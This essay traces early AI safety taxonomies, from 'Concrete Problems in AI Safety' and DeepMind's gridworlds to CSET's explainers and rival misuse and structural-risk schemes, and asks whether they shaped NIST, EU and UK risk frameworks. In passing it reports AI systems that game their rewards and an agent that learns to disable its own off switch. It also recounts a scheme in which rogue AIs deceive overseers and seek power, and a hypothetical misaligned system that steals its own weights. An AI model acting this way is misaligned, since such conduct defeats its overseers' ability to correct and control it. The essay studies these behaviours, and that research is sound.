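# Early AI safety taxonomies and their influence on NIST, EU and UK risk frameworks

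## The taxonomies, the government frameworks and how influence can be tested

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the risks of artificial intelligence, or the research problems behind them, into named categories. Researchers at AI laboratories, universities and policy institutes published several short ones between 2016 and 2022. The best known came in 2018 from safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. It divided AI safety into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), specification (conveying to a system what its designers want) and assurance (being able to understand and oversee the system). In the same years governments began to write risk frameworks, documents that set out which AI risks organisations should look for and how to handle them. Some of the same words appear in both the taxonomies and the frameworks, but that alone doesn't show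 whether officials took them from the researchers.

### What a taxonomy does in policy

Officials use a taxonomy somewhat as a clerk uses a filing system: a risk with a folder gets attention and a risk without one tends to go missing. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, describe how people classify harms in order to measure them and to track progress in reducing them. Hate speech is their example. Once it has a category, a developer can count how often a model produces it, ask how badly the outputs hurt people, and watch whether the rate falls. (They also think that general categories are too coarse to use as they stand. Schools tolerate more surveillance than the rest of society does, so a heading like "privacy" needs reworking before a school can act on it.)

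Categories also affect who has to act. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is about a meeting of more than 400 people held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. ("SI" is "super intelligence", which US agencies have written in place of "AI" since September 2026.) NIST separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Most organisations already have someone responsible for handling cyberattacks, and NIST has long had guidelines for responding to them, but it is much less obvious who is responsible for an "unintended action".

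Some risks fall between two categories. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool makes a wrong suggestion with high confidence, and a tired doctor accepts it. If the hospital's risk register has one heading for system faults and another for staff errors, the case fits both but may not be recorded under either. The engineers can show that the tool met its accuracy target, and managers can point out that the doctor had the final say. The hospital needs to know how often doctors accept wrong suggestions, but nobody measures it.

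Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale in *The AI Risk Repository*. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and coded most of them as caused by a human, an AI system or "other". About 21% of the coded risks went into "other", because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and machines. The hospital case is hard to place in this scheme but fits easily in their second, which sorts risks by area of harm and has a separate heading for over-reliance on AI.

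### The authors and their documents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, listed five research problems before DeepMind published its three-part split. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later offered an alternative scheme with four areas, which Hendrycks (2023) summarizes as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

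The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, was the main group that brought the split to Washington. It publishes policy explainers, short papers that present a technical field to officials and legislators. In the opening paper of its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, CSET sorts the field's problems into robustness, assurance and specification, and limits the field to technical solutions. It treats operator training as important but outside its scope, so most of the hospital case would fall outside too. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, then mapped published research for CSET under robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which roughly match the three categories. CSET has also studied classification itself as a policy tool, analysing more than 1,800 classifications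 of AI systems that survey respondents made with several competing frameworks.

NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023 and is now revising it.

The European Commission is the EU's executive arm and proposes its laws. In 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, who wrote the non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, an EU regulation that is legally binding and carries penalties. The Act sets different rules for prohibited practices, high-risk systems and systems that raise transparency concerns, and leaves most other systems unregulated, so a company's duties depend on the category its product falls into.

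Even so, much of the binding text does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the last rules for high-risk systems take effect in August 2028. Companies that follow harmonised European standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard only in October 2026. They are still writing most of the technical detail behind the Act's requirements. Lawmakers have meanwhile amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement (2026) stresses that the changes keep the risk-based approach, and EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026.

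The UK has no general AI law. In 2021 the government published a roadmap for AI assurance, using "assurance" in the safety-engineering sense of giving others justified confidence in a system. In a 2023 white paper, it asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles that have no statutory force. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and publishes research but cannot compel companies to do anything. The institute has also housed the staff of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments back.

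The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI Principles in 2019, one of which concerns "robustness, security and safety". Officials in Washington, Brussels and London all had access to that text.

### Which came first

NIST drafted its framework in public, and its *AI RMF Development* page (2021) records the stages. The table lists these stages alongside the taxonomies and the European and British documents.

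| Date | Taxonomies and explainers | Government and intergovernmental documents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | |
| September 2018 | DeepMind's three-part split | |
| December 2018 | | High-Level Expert Group: draft guidelines |
| April 2019 | | High-Level Expert Group: final guidelines |
| May 2019 | | OECD AI Principles |
| March 2021 | CSET: first explainers on AI safety | |
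| April 2021 | | European Commission: proposal for the AI Act |
| July 2021 | | NIST: request for information on the AI RMF |
| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | |
| October 2021 | | NIST: draft taxonomy of AI risk |
| December 2021 | CSET: explainer on specification | NIST: concept paper for the AI RMF; UK: roadmap for AI assurance |
| February 2022 | Toner and Acharya: map of safety research | |
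| March 2022 | | NIST: first draft of the AI RMF |
| August 2022 | | NIST: second draft of the AI RMF |
| January 2023 | | NIST: AI RMF 1.0 |
| March 2023 | | UK: white paper on AI regulation |
| November 2023 | | UK: AI Safety Institute founded |
| July 2024 | | EU: AI Act published; NIST: profile for generative AI |
| January 2025 | | First full International AI Safety Report |
| March 2026 | Slattery and colleagues: risk repository, journal version | |
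| April 2026 | | NIST: concept note on critical infrastructure |
| June 2026 | | EU: amendment of the AI Act approved |

The dates rule out some claims of influence. CSET's explainers cannot have shaped the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, which came out two years earlier. The explainers appeared about a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but the Commission had been working on that text for much longer. DeepMind's split came less than three months before the expert group's first draft, so any borrowing must have been quick.

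CSET's work came early enough that it could have influenced NIST. CSET published its overview four months before NIST asked the public for information, and its explainer on specification came out in the same month as NIST's concept paper, before both of the 2022 drafts. If the three-part split entered any of these frameworks through CSET, the AI RMF is the most likely one.

### Four tests of influence

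Correct dates show only that influence was possible. Historians of ideas have long disagreed about what else is needed to establish it, and Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, describes one such dispute. In 1895 the German jurist Georg Jellinek traced the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 to the bills of rights of the American states, partly by setting similar passages side by side. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy replied in 1902 that the French Enlightenment, above all Rousseau, mattered as much, and he too argued by comparing texts. Neither man defined influence, although Jellinek used the word 32 times across the original essay and a later reply. Historians now see the Declaration as the product of many compromises. Carvalho concludes that people too readily infer a common cause from a resemblance, and that comparing words cannot by itself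 establish influence.

Comparing words is still worth doing, but it needs company. Four tests are available here, and each has its own blind spot.

A citation is the plainest evidence of influence. If a NIST report cites a CSET explainer, someone on the drafting team knew of it. But that person may have cited it only for a minor point, or added it after the categories were settled. Missing citations are harder to interpret, because statutes have no bibliographies and officials often pick up an idea from a briefing without learning where it began. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence against influence in a law, and stronger evidence in a technical report with a hundred references.

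Wording can identify a source when it is distinctive enough, as "specification" may be. To most engineers a specification is a list of requirements that a product must meet. In the three-part split it means the problem of getting a system to do what its designers intend, and a government text that used the word in this second sense would point fairly clearly to AI safety research. This test misses any idea that officials put into their own words, and it can also suggest influence where there was none. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, warned against relying on "chance similarity of terminology". His example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators can easily read this as the separation of powers, a doctrine that belongs to a much later debate. Slattery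 and colleagues found the same problem in the AI literature, where "privacy" may mean that a model does not leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

The American switch to "super intelligence" is a recent example of shared wording that doesn't come from shared thinking. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, explains that federal agencies must use the new term in documents other than statutes, while the legal definition of AI is unchanged. By the next day NIST had changed the heading of its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems". Two agencies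 may both write "SI systems" because they are following the same order, without having read each other's work.

A documented channel is a recorded route by which an idea could have passed from a taxonomy to a framework, such as a comment on a draft, an adviser who worked on both, or a shared author. NIST kept unusually good records of this kind. According to its online *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and their feedback is public. But with so many contributors, almost any idea in the field had a route in, and a comment shows only that its author tried to influence the draft. Conversations leave no record, and the closed negotiations in which the EU institutions settle their laws leave little. Influence can also run the other way, from a government draft to the think tank that comments on it.

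Another test is to look for an older source. If an earlier text explains the wording equally well, the case for the taxonomy's influence weakens. Skinner similarly argued that a historian who claims influence should show that the later writer knew the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have arrived at it independently. He admitted that the last condition is very hard to meet. In AI policy the second is also hard, because governments deliberately share vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues quote a joint roadmap of the EU and the United States that calls "shared terminologies and taxonomies" essential, so a phrase in a NIST draft may have come from the EU. Looking for older sources can also lead a researcher to miss real influence. An official may first encounter an old engineering idea in a CSET explainer, in which case the explainer had an influence even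 though the idea was not new.

Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, argues that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That is probably right if proof means excluding every alternative. A weaker standard seems good enough for government documents, whose drafts and comments often survive. A documented channel between a taxonomy and a framework makes influence possible. Influence becomes likely if the two also share distinctive wording that no older source explains equally well.

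### Why "robustness" alone proves little

"Robustness" is the word that the taxonomies and the government frameworks most visibly share, but it is weak evidence of influence because other technical fields used it earlier. In 1953 the statistician George Box described tests as robust if their results hold up when the data depart from the assumed bell curve. By the 1980s control engineers had a field called robust control, in which they designed controllers that keep an aircraft or a chemical plant stable even when the mathematical model behind the design is somewhat wrong. In 1990 the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defined robustness in its software engineering glossary as how well a system functions when it receives invalid inputs or runs under stress.

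CSET defines robustness as a system's ability to keep operating within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A sentence in a government draft that asks for AI to be robust under unexpected conditions would fit that definition and the IEEE's about equally well. CSET also acknowledges the term's older roots in its explainers, citing control theory as a field that already offers the kind of guarantee machine learning lacks. And NIST employs many statisticians and engineers, who would have used the word "robust" even if DeepMind and CSET had never published.

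A longer definition might be more informative. In the three-part split, robustness covers both unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attack, whereas the IEEE's glossary entry doesn't mention attackers, whom engineers usually treat under security. A government text that puts both under "robustness" is therefore closer to the AI safety usage than to the older one. Even so, this wouldn't identify DeepMind or CSET as the source, because machine-learning researchers with no particular interest in AI safety had been calling resistance to attack "robustness" for years.

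## How robustness, assurance and specification were defined

Researchers took about five years to turn a list of technical problems into the three categories that officials could read about: robustness, assurance and specification. They changed the terms along the way, "assurance" most of all, so anyone looking for the scheme in a government document has to know which version its drafters could have read.

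### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought those scenarios encouraged loose speculation, so they used a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example and traced each accident to the point in the robot's design or training where it began.

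Some accidents begin with the wrong objective. If designers reward a cleaning robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker, which is a negative side effect. Penalizing it for breaking the vase would not fully solve the problem, because nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. If the designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose.

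An objective can also be right but too much work to check. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones. The office staff could settle every doubtful case, but they would soon tire of being asked. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. Their last two problems can arise even with a correct objective, because the robot has to learn. It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, so it needs "safe exploration". It might also use habits learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Researchers call this change in conditions between training and use distributional shift.

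In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", robustness appears only in the name of one of the five problems, "robustness to distributional shift", and none of the five involves an attacker. Amodei and colleagues supported work on security, privacy and fairness but left it out of the paper.

### A rule for separating robustness from specification

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems like these into small games. In each game, called a gridworld, an agent moves one square at a time on a board of at most ten by ten squares. The agent is a reinforcement-learning program, which tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many of the gridworlds, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step.

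The DeepMind team wrote two scoring functions for every grid. The reward function, *R*, produces the points that the agent sees. The performance function, *R\**, measures how well the agent did what its designers wanted, including how safely it did it, and the agent never sees this score. The rule for classifying a problem follows from comparing the two:

- If *R* = *R\**, it is a robustness problem. The agent has the right objective, but something makes that objective hard to achieve.
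- If *R* ≠ *R\**, it is a specification problem. The reward leaves out something that the designers care about.

The side-effects grid is a specification problem. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be permanently stuck, or take a longer route that pushes it sideways and leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports the scores. The short route earns a reward of 45, but a penalty of 10 for the cornered box, which the agent can't see, lowers its performance to 35. The longer route takes two more steps and scores 43 for both reward and performance. An agent that maximises reward will therefore take the short route, which earns two more points of reward but scores eight points lower on performance.

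Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms that were then recent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. In this one both learned to collect a high reward and paid no attention to whether the box could be moved back. They did the same sort of thing in a boat race, where the agent earns three points whenever it crosses an arrow clockwise. Both algorithms found that stepping back and forth over a single arrow pays as well as sailing round the track. (The grid copies a fault that researchers had found in the video game CoastRunners.)

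One could fairly object that nobody could pass such a test, since the agent cannot know about a penalty it never sees. Leike and colleagues partly agreed. They expected both algorithms to fail because neither had a mechanism for handling a faulty reward. But they also expected designers of real systems to leave things out of the reward, and they wanted agents that would follow the intent behind an objective. The results are better read as a demonstration of the problem than as a discovery about A2C or Rainbow.

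The lava grid is the clearest example of a robustness problem. The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then faces a test grid where the bridge has moved one square. Reward and performance are identical here, so falling into the lava lowers both. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C −78.5, although an agent that crossed safely by a direct route would have finished above zero. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

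Leike and colleagues suggested that safety researchers should give specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust usually collects more reward, so the ordinary pressure to improve already favours robustness, but an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

The rule is precise, but it classifies tasks by how they are scored, not by the hazard they present. In the off-switch grid, a square on the agent's path has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode, and a button elsewhere disables this mechanism. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. Leike and colleagues counted this as a specification problem. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, however, reward and performance are always equal in this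 grid, which would make it a robustness problem under the 2017 rule.

Another grid has moved the opposite way, from robustness to specification. It contains a flask of whisky that gives the agent five points and then makes most of its moves random. This was a robustness problem in 2017 because moving randomly loses the agent reward anyway. The 2026 version deducts the five points from the hidden performance score, so the score now differs from the reward. Under this rule, a government text that describes a hazard but not the system's objective often can't be placed in either category.

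The original division is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to language models, which receive the grids as text with no description of the goal, the rewards or the safety issue.

The table shows where the main problems stood before DeepMind added assurance.

| Problem | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Leike and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Specification |
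| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Specification |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check | Left out |
| Safe exploration | Learning process | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | Learning process | Robustness |
| Attackers | Not among the five | Robustness |
| Off switch | Mentioned under side effects | Specification |
| Interpretability | Not among the five | Left out |

In 2017, attackers were grouped with unfamiliar conditions under "robustness" because an attacker makes reward harder to get without making the reward wrong.

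Leike and colleagues left out interpretability (the study of how to understand a system's decisions) and scalable oversight because both are hard to represent as a grid, but stressed that they did not consider either unimportant. They also warned that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none, and wanted interpretability and formal verification to supplement testing.

### DeepMind adds assurance

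On 27 September 2018 Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and Vishal Maini published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, the first post on DeepMind's new safety research blog. It added assurance as a third area alongside specification and robustness. Ortega and Maini expected their views to evolve and offered the three areas as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", in a passage that Vika (2018) quoted when announcing the post in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The split began partly as a way of organising the blog, since later posts were meant to fit broadly within it.

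Robustness covered roughly the same problems as it had in the gridworlds. Toner and Acharya summarize DeepMind's version as distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Assurance meant that people could understand a system and control it while it was running. This category included interpretability, which now had a place in the scheme, and the off switch, which fits more naturally here than under specification because it is a means of control.

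Ortega and Maini also introduced new terms for specification, distinguishing the "ideal" specification (what the designers wish for) from the "revealed" specification (what the system actually does). Within weeks, Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list from the University of York, pointed other safety engineers to DeepMind's terms and added that the gap they describe also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software.

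These terms are easier to explain than two reward functions, but they make the rule less clear. In the lava grid, the designers wrote down the right objective and the agent still ran into the lava, so its revealed behaviour is far from the ideal. This is purely a robustness failure under the gridworlds rule, but it also looks like a specification failure under the new terms.

### From assurance to interpretability

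CSET began publishing its explainers for officials in March 2021. The overview defines specification as ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions. This definition and the one for robustness are close to DeepMind's. The definition of assurance is narrower. It requires that people be able to establish that a system can be "analyzed and understood easily by human operators", but omits control, which DeepMind included. The overview does not cover operator training or how to integrate AI into existing networks.

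CSET's next two papers each focused on one part of a category. The robustness paper focused on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The assurance paper focused on interpretability, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) introduced as "a means to enable assurance". Tim Rudner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, and Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy.

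Most of Rudner and Toner's paper explains why modern AI is hard to understand. A simple model might predict a salary by multiplying a person's age by one number and years of schooling by another, and anyone can see which matters more. A deep neural network may contain billions of such numbers, and researchers can read all of them without learning why the network mistook a cat for a dog. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, help a little. One map showed that a model recognised a sailboat partly from the sea around it. But such maps don't show what might have led to a different outcome. Rudner and Toner suggested that using simpler models where possible might be the best option for now. They did not discuss how an operator would stop a system that was going wrong.

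Safety engineers usually treat interpretability as one tool among several. Ward, writing for a York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, calls it one way to provide assurance that a system will be sufficiently safe, where "assurance" has the engineering sense of justified confidence. Rudner and Toner's phrase in March 2021 was compatible with that, but by December they no longer distinguished interpretability from assurance. In the series' paper on specification, they wrote that the two papers after the overview had described problems of robustness and of assurance, although the second of those papers is entirely about interpretability.

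This makes influence harder to trace. A reader of the CSET series might well have taken "assurance" as a demand that AI be explainable or interpretable, but officials had other reasons to demand that. Rudner and Toner themselves connected interpretability to legal rights to an explanation, for example when a job applicant sues for discrimination. An explainability requirement in a government framework is therefore poor evidence that its drafters had read CSET. A clause that combines understanding a system with being able to control it during operation would be somewhat closer to DeepMind's definition.

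### The paper on specification

Rudner and Toner's December paper is more useful for comparing wording. It distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes to capture this, which in this example rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. It will usually be an imperfect stand-in for the ideal. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world.

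Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a pupil copies homework to get a good mark. One of their examples is again the racing boat, which loops round a harbour and repeatedly sets itself on fire to earn points.

Amazon trained a recruiting tool on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but in effect it had asked for candidates like its existing staff, and the tool marked down résumés that contained words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner considered slow and subtle failures like this more worrying for policymakers than a robot that exploits a bug in a simulator, because engineers usually catch the robot's failure before deployment. They suggested that officials ask what objective a system has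 and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage.

CSET did not cite Ortega and Maini's post in the paper's sixteen endnotes, but it did thank Maini for feedback, and the terms "ideal specification" and "revealed specification" are distinctive enough to make the source fairly plain. If CSET could borrow vocabulary without citing the source, even in a paper with endnotes, then a missing citation in a government framework is only weak evidence against influence.

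A later paper in the series is about getting models to express how uncertain they are, and no longer about one of the three categories. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, this should lead people to rely less blindly on AI outputs and systems to take fewer harmful actions in unusual circumstances. The first benefit would belong under assurance and the second under robustness.

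### AI accidents and what CSET asked for

CSET applied the three categories to policy most directly in July 2021, the month NIST asked the public for information on its planned framework. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) sorted failures into robustness, assurance and specification, and credited these categories to Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team. Maini had commented on this paper too.

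They explained the categories with invented accidents, most of them modelled on real incidents. Two involve an electricity company that uses a program to decide when its power stations run. In the first, an engineer elsewhere accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data appear to show a huge oversupply of power, so the program shuts down several plants and causes a regional blackout. This is a robustness failure, because an abnormal input made the system malfunction. The company then adds a filter for bad data. During a heat wave, the new version earns large profits by switching plants up and down very rapidly, until dozens of turbines break and cause another blackout. This is a specification failure, because the data were fine but the program's objective didn't include wear on the equipment.

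Arnold and Toner say a failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system during operation. They bring back control and much else that the March overview had set aside. In one scenario, a program that directs New York's ambulances suddenly sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers see this but do not intervene, because the program's odd decisions have always turned out well before. In another, an autopilot overrides its pilots and the plane crashes. Arnold and Toner also blame poor interfaces, and they list untrained or distracted users among the factors that make accidents more likely.

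The case of a tired doctor who accepts a diagnostic tool's mistake fell mostly outside that overview but would fit quite well here. An official's idea of assurance could depend on which of the two papers they had read.

Arnold and Toner asked the US government to do four things. The first was to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. The government might offer confidentiality to companies that report, and might legally require them to disclose some incidents. Second, they asked for more money for safety research, since it received almost none of the billions spent on AI research. Third, they wanted Congress to fund a National AI Testbed, a NIST-run platform for stress-testing public and private systems. Fourth, they recommended working with allies and international bodies, and possibly with China, which faced the same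 accident risks.

Only the request for research funding uses the three categories again. Arnold and Toner knew that Congress had already told NIST to write a framework for reducing AI risks, and they presented the testbed as a complement to it. They complained that there was no commonly accepted definition of safe AI, but they did not propose that NIST build its framework around robustness, specification and assurance, and NIST could have followed every recommendation in the paper without doing so.

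### Counting the research

In February 2022 Toner and Acharya used a related scheme to measure how much safety research existed. They drew their categories from the DeepMind post and a list of research topics for a fellowship at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They kept robustness but replaced assurance with interpretability and specification with reward learning. Reward learning techniques let a system work out its objective from people's behaviour or feedback, so they are one possible remedy for specification problems, not another name for them.

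The researchers worked from CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by how they cite each other. Using keywords drawn from summaries of the field, they picked out 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each and kept 13 clusters. They then estimated the share of relevant papers in each from a sample of titles and abstracts, and kept the eight clusters where that share was at least 40%.

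| Category | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 |

The map's AI clusters held more than 1.9 million papers in total, from which Toner and Acharya inferred that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. The figure is rough because some papers in the eight clusters had little to do with safety, while safety papers in other clusters went uncounted. The United States led in all three categories. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, perhaps because its data protection law had raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation.

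Toner and Acharya found robustness the most cohesive category and noted that adversarial examples dominated it. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was about almost nothing else. They wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn attention away from related problems. Their method may have added to the imbalance. They left "distributional shift" out of the keywords because researchers use the term throughout machine learning, but kept "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning", so the search would find work on attackers more easily than work on unfamiliar conditions.

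Reward learning fit least well, since much of the work in its clusters aimed only to make robots respond better to their users. Its keywords included "corrigibility", a researchers' term for an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown. The off-switch problem had started under specification in 2017, suited assurance better in 2018, and was now beside specification again.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET data project, later replaced the keyword method with a classifier. It wrote a definition of AI safety research with CSET staff, who used it to label articles, and then trained the classifier on their labels.

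## Rival ways of dividing AI risk

Robustness, specification and assurance all concern a single AI system and the people who design or run it. They don't cover fraud committed with a system that works perfectly, or a company that cuts its safety tests short because a competitor is about to launch. Other researchers started from malicious users, competition or victims, while governments and safety engineers had different starting points.

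### Who causes the harm, and whether they mean to

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm on purpose. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Helen Toner, who later co-wrote CSET's explainers. The group knew the safety literature and distinguished their subject, deliberate harm, from the unintended harm that safety researchers studied.

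They sorted threats by what the attacker puts at risk:

- Digital security. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one person, used to take so much work that few people were worth the effort. With AI, a fraudster can tailor messages to thousands.
- Physical security. An attacker might crash self-driving cars, or send out a swarm of small drones too numerous for people to steer.
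- Political security. A government might use AI to analyse mass surveillance data, and a propagandist might use it to fake videos.

An adversarial example is reasonably classed under digital security here, because an attacker can use it, and under robustness in the three-part split, because it exposes a weakness in the model.

In their report on malicious uses of AI, Brundage and colleagues left out mass unemployment, a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They thought these threats were urgent but excluded them because they can arise without malicious intent.

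Allan Dafoe, another of the 26, took up those omissions a year later with Remco Zwetsloot. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most people by then divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, although the causes often go back much further.

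Their main example was an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

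Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such causes structural. AI can in turn change the situation in which people make decisions. If AI helped one country track another's nuclear submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned and no one misused one. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy. They also wanted more work on shared rules, since a single company or country often can't remove the pressure alone.

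The structural perspective is meant for cases where the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved differently. The Uber crash does not fit this clearly, because an engineer who insisted on leaving emergency braking on might have saved the pedestrian. The pressure would still have remained, however, and could have caused a different accident later.

The choice of label also affects who gets the blame. In the comments on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person placed negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, replied in the same discussion that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A regulator who classified the Uber crash as structural might therefore find it harder to justify fining the company.

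Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, limited themselves to disasters on a very large scale. They thought that existing accounts were scattered and mostly written for specialists, so they put together a scheme for a general audience. It has four sources of risk, each with its own type of cause:

| Source of risk | Type of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
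| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen |
| AI race | Structural | Armies hand decisions to AI because their rivals have |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A laboratory leaks a dangerous model |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system deceives its overseers and seeks power |

Organisational risks are the most distinctive of the four. Hendrycks and colleagues used the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters to argue that organisations can cause catastrophes even without much competition. They also described an accident at OpenAI, where researchers tidying their code mistakenly flipped the sign of a reward. A model they were training to be helpful learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text, and kept doing so overnight because nobody stopped it. Under the rule DeepMind used in its gridworlds, this is a specification problem because the reward was wrong, and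 the remedy is to find better ways of writing rewards. If the accident is classed as an organisational risk, the remedies are audits, several layers of defence and a stronger safety culture.

The four sources of risk can interact. In one scenario, competition leads a company to spend less on security, someone leaks its model, and a malicious user gets hold of it. In a later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks matches the four sources to chapters on governance, collective action, safety engineering and single AI systems, but calls the match imperfect because many of the risks fall under more than one of these topics.

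DeepMind itself adopted a scheme of this kind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It groups risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because risks that are alike in this respect tend to have similar remedies:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The remedies are mostly those of security, such as restricting access and monitoring users.
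- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving persuasive answers that it knows are wrong. DeepMind would try to train this out, but would also treat the model as an untrusted insider.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
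- Structural risks: the harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. The DeepMind team expected ordinary testing to prevent most severe mistakes, and thought structural risks usually need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. They also warned that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

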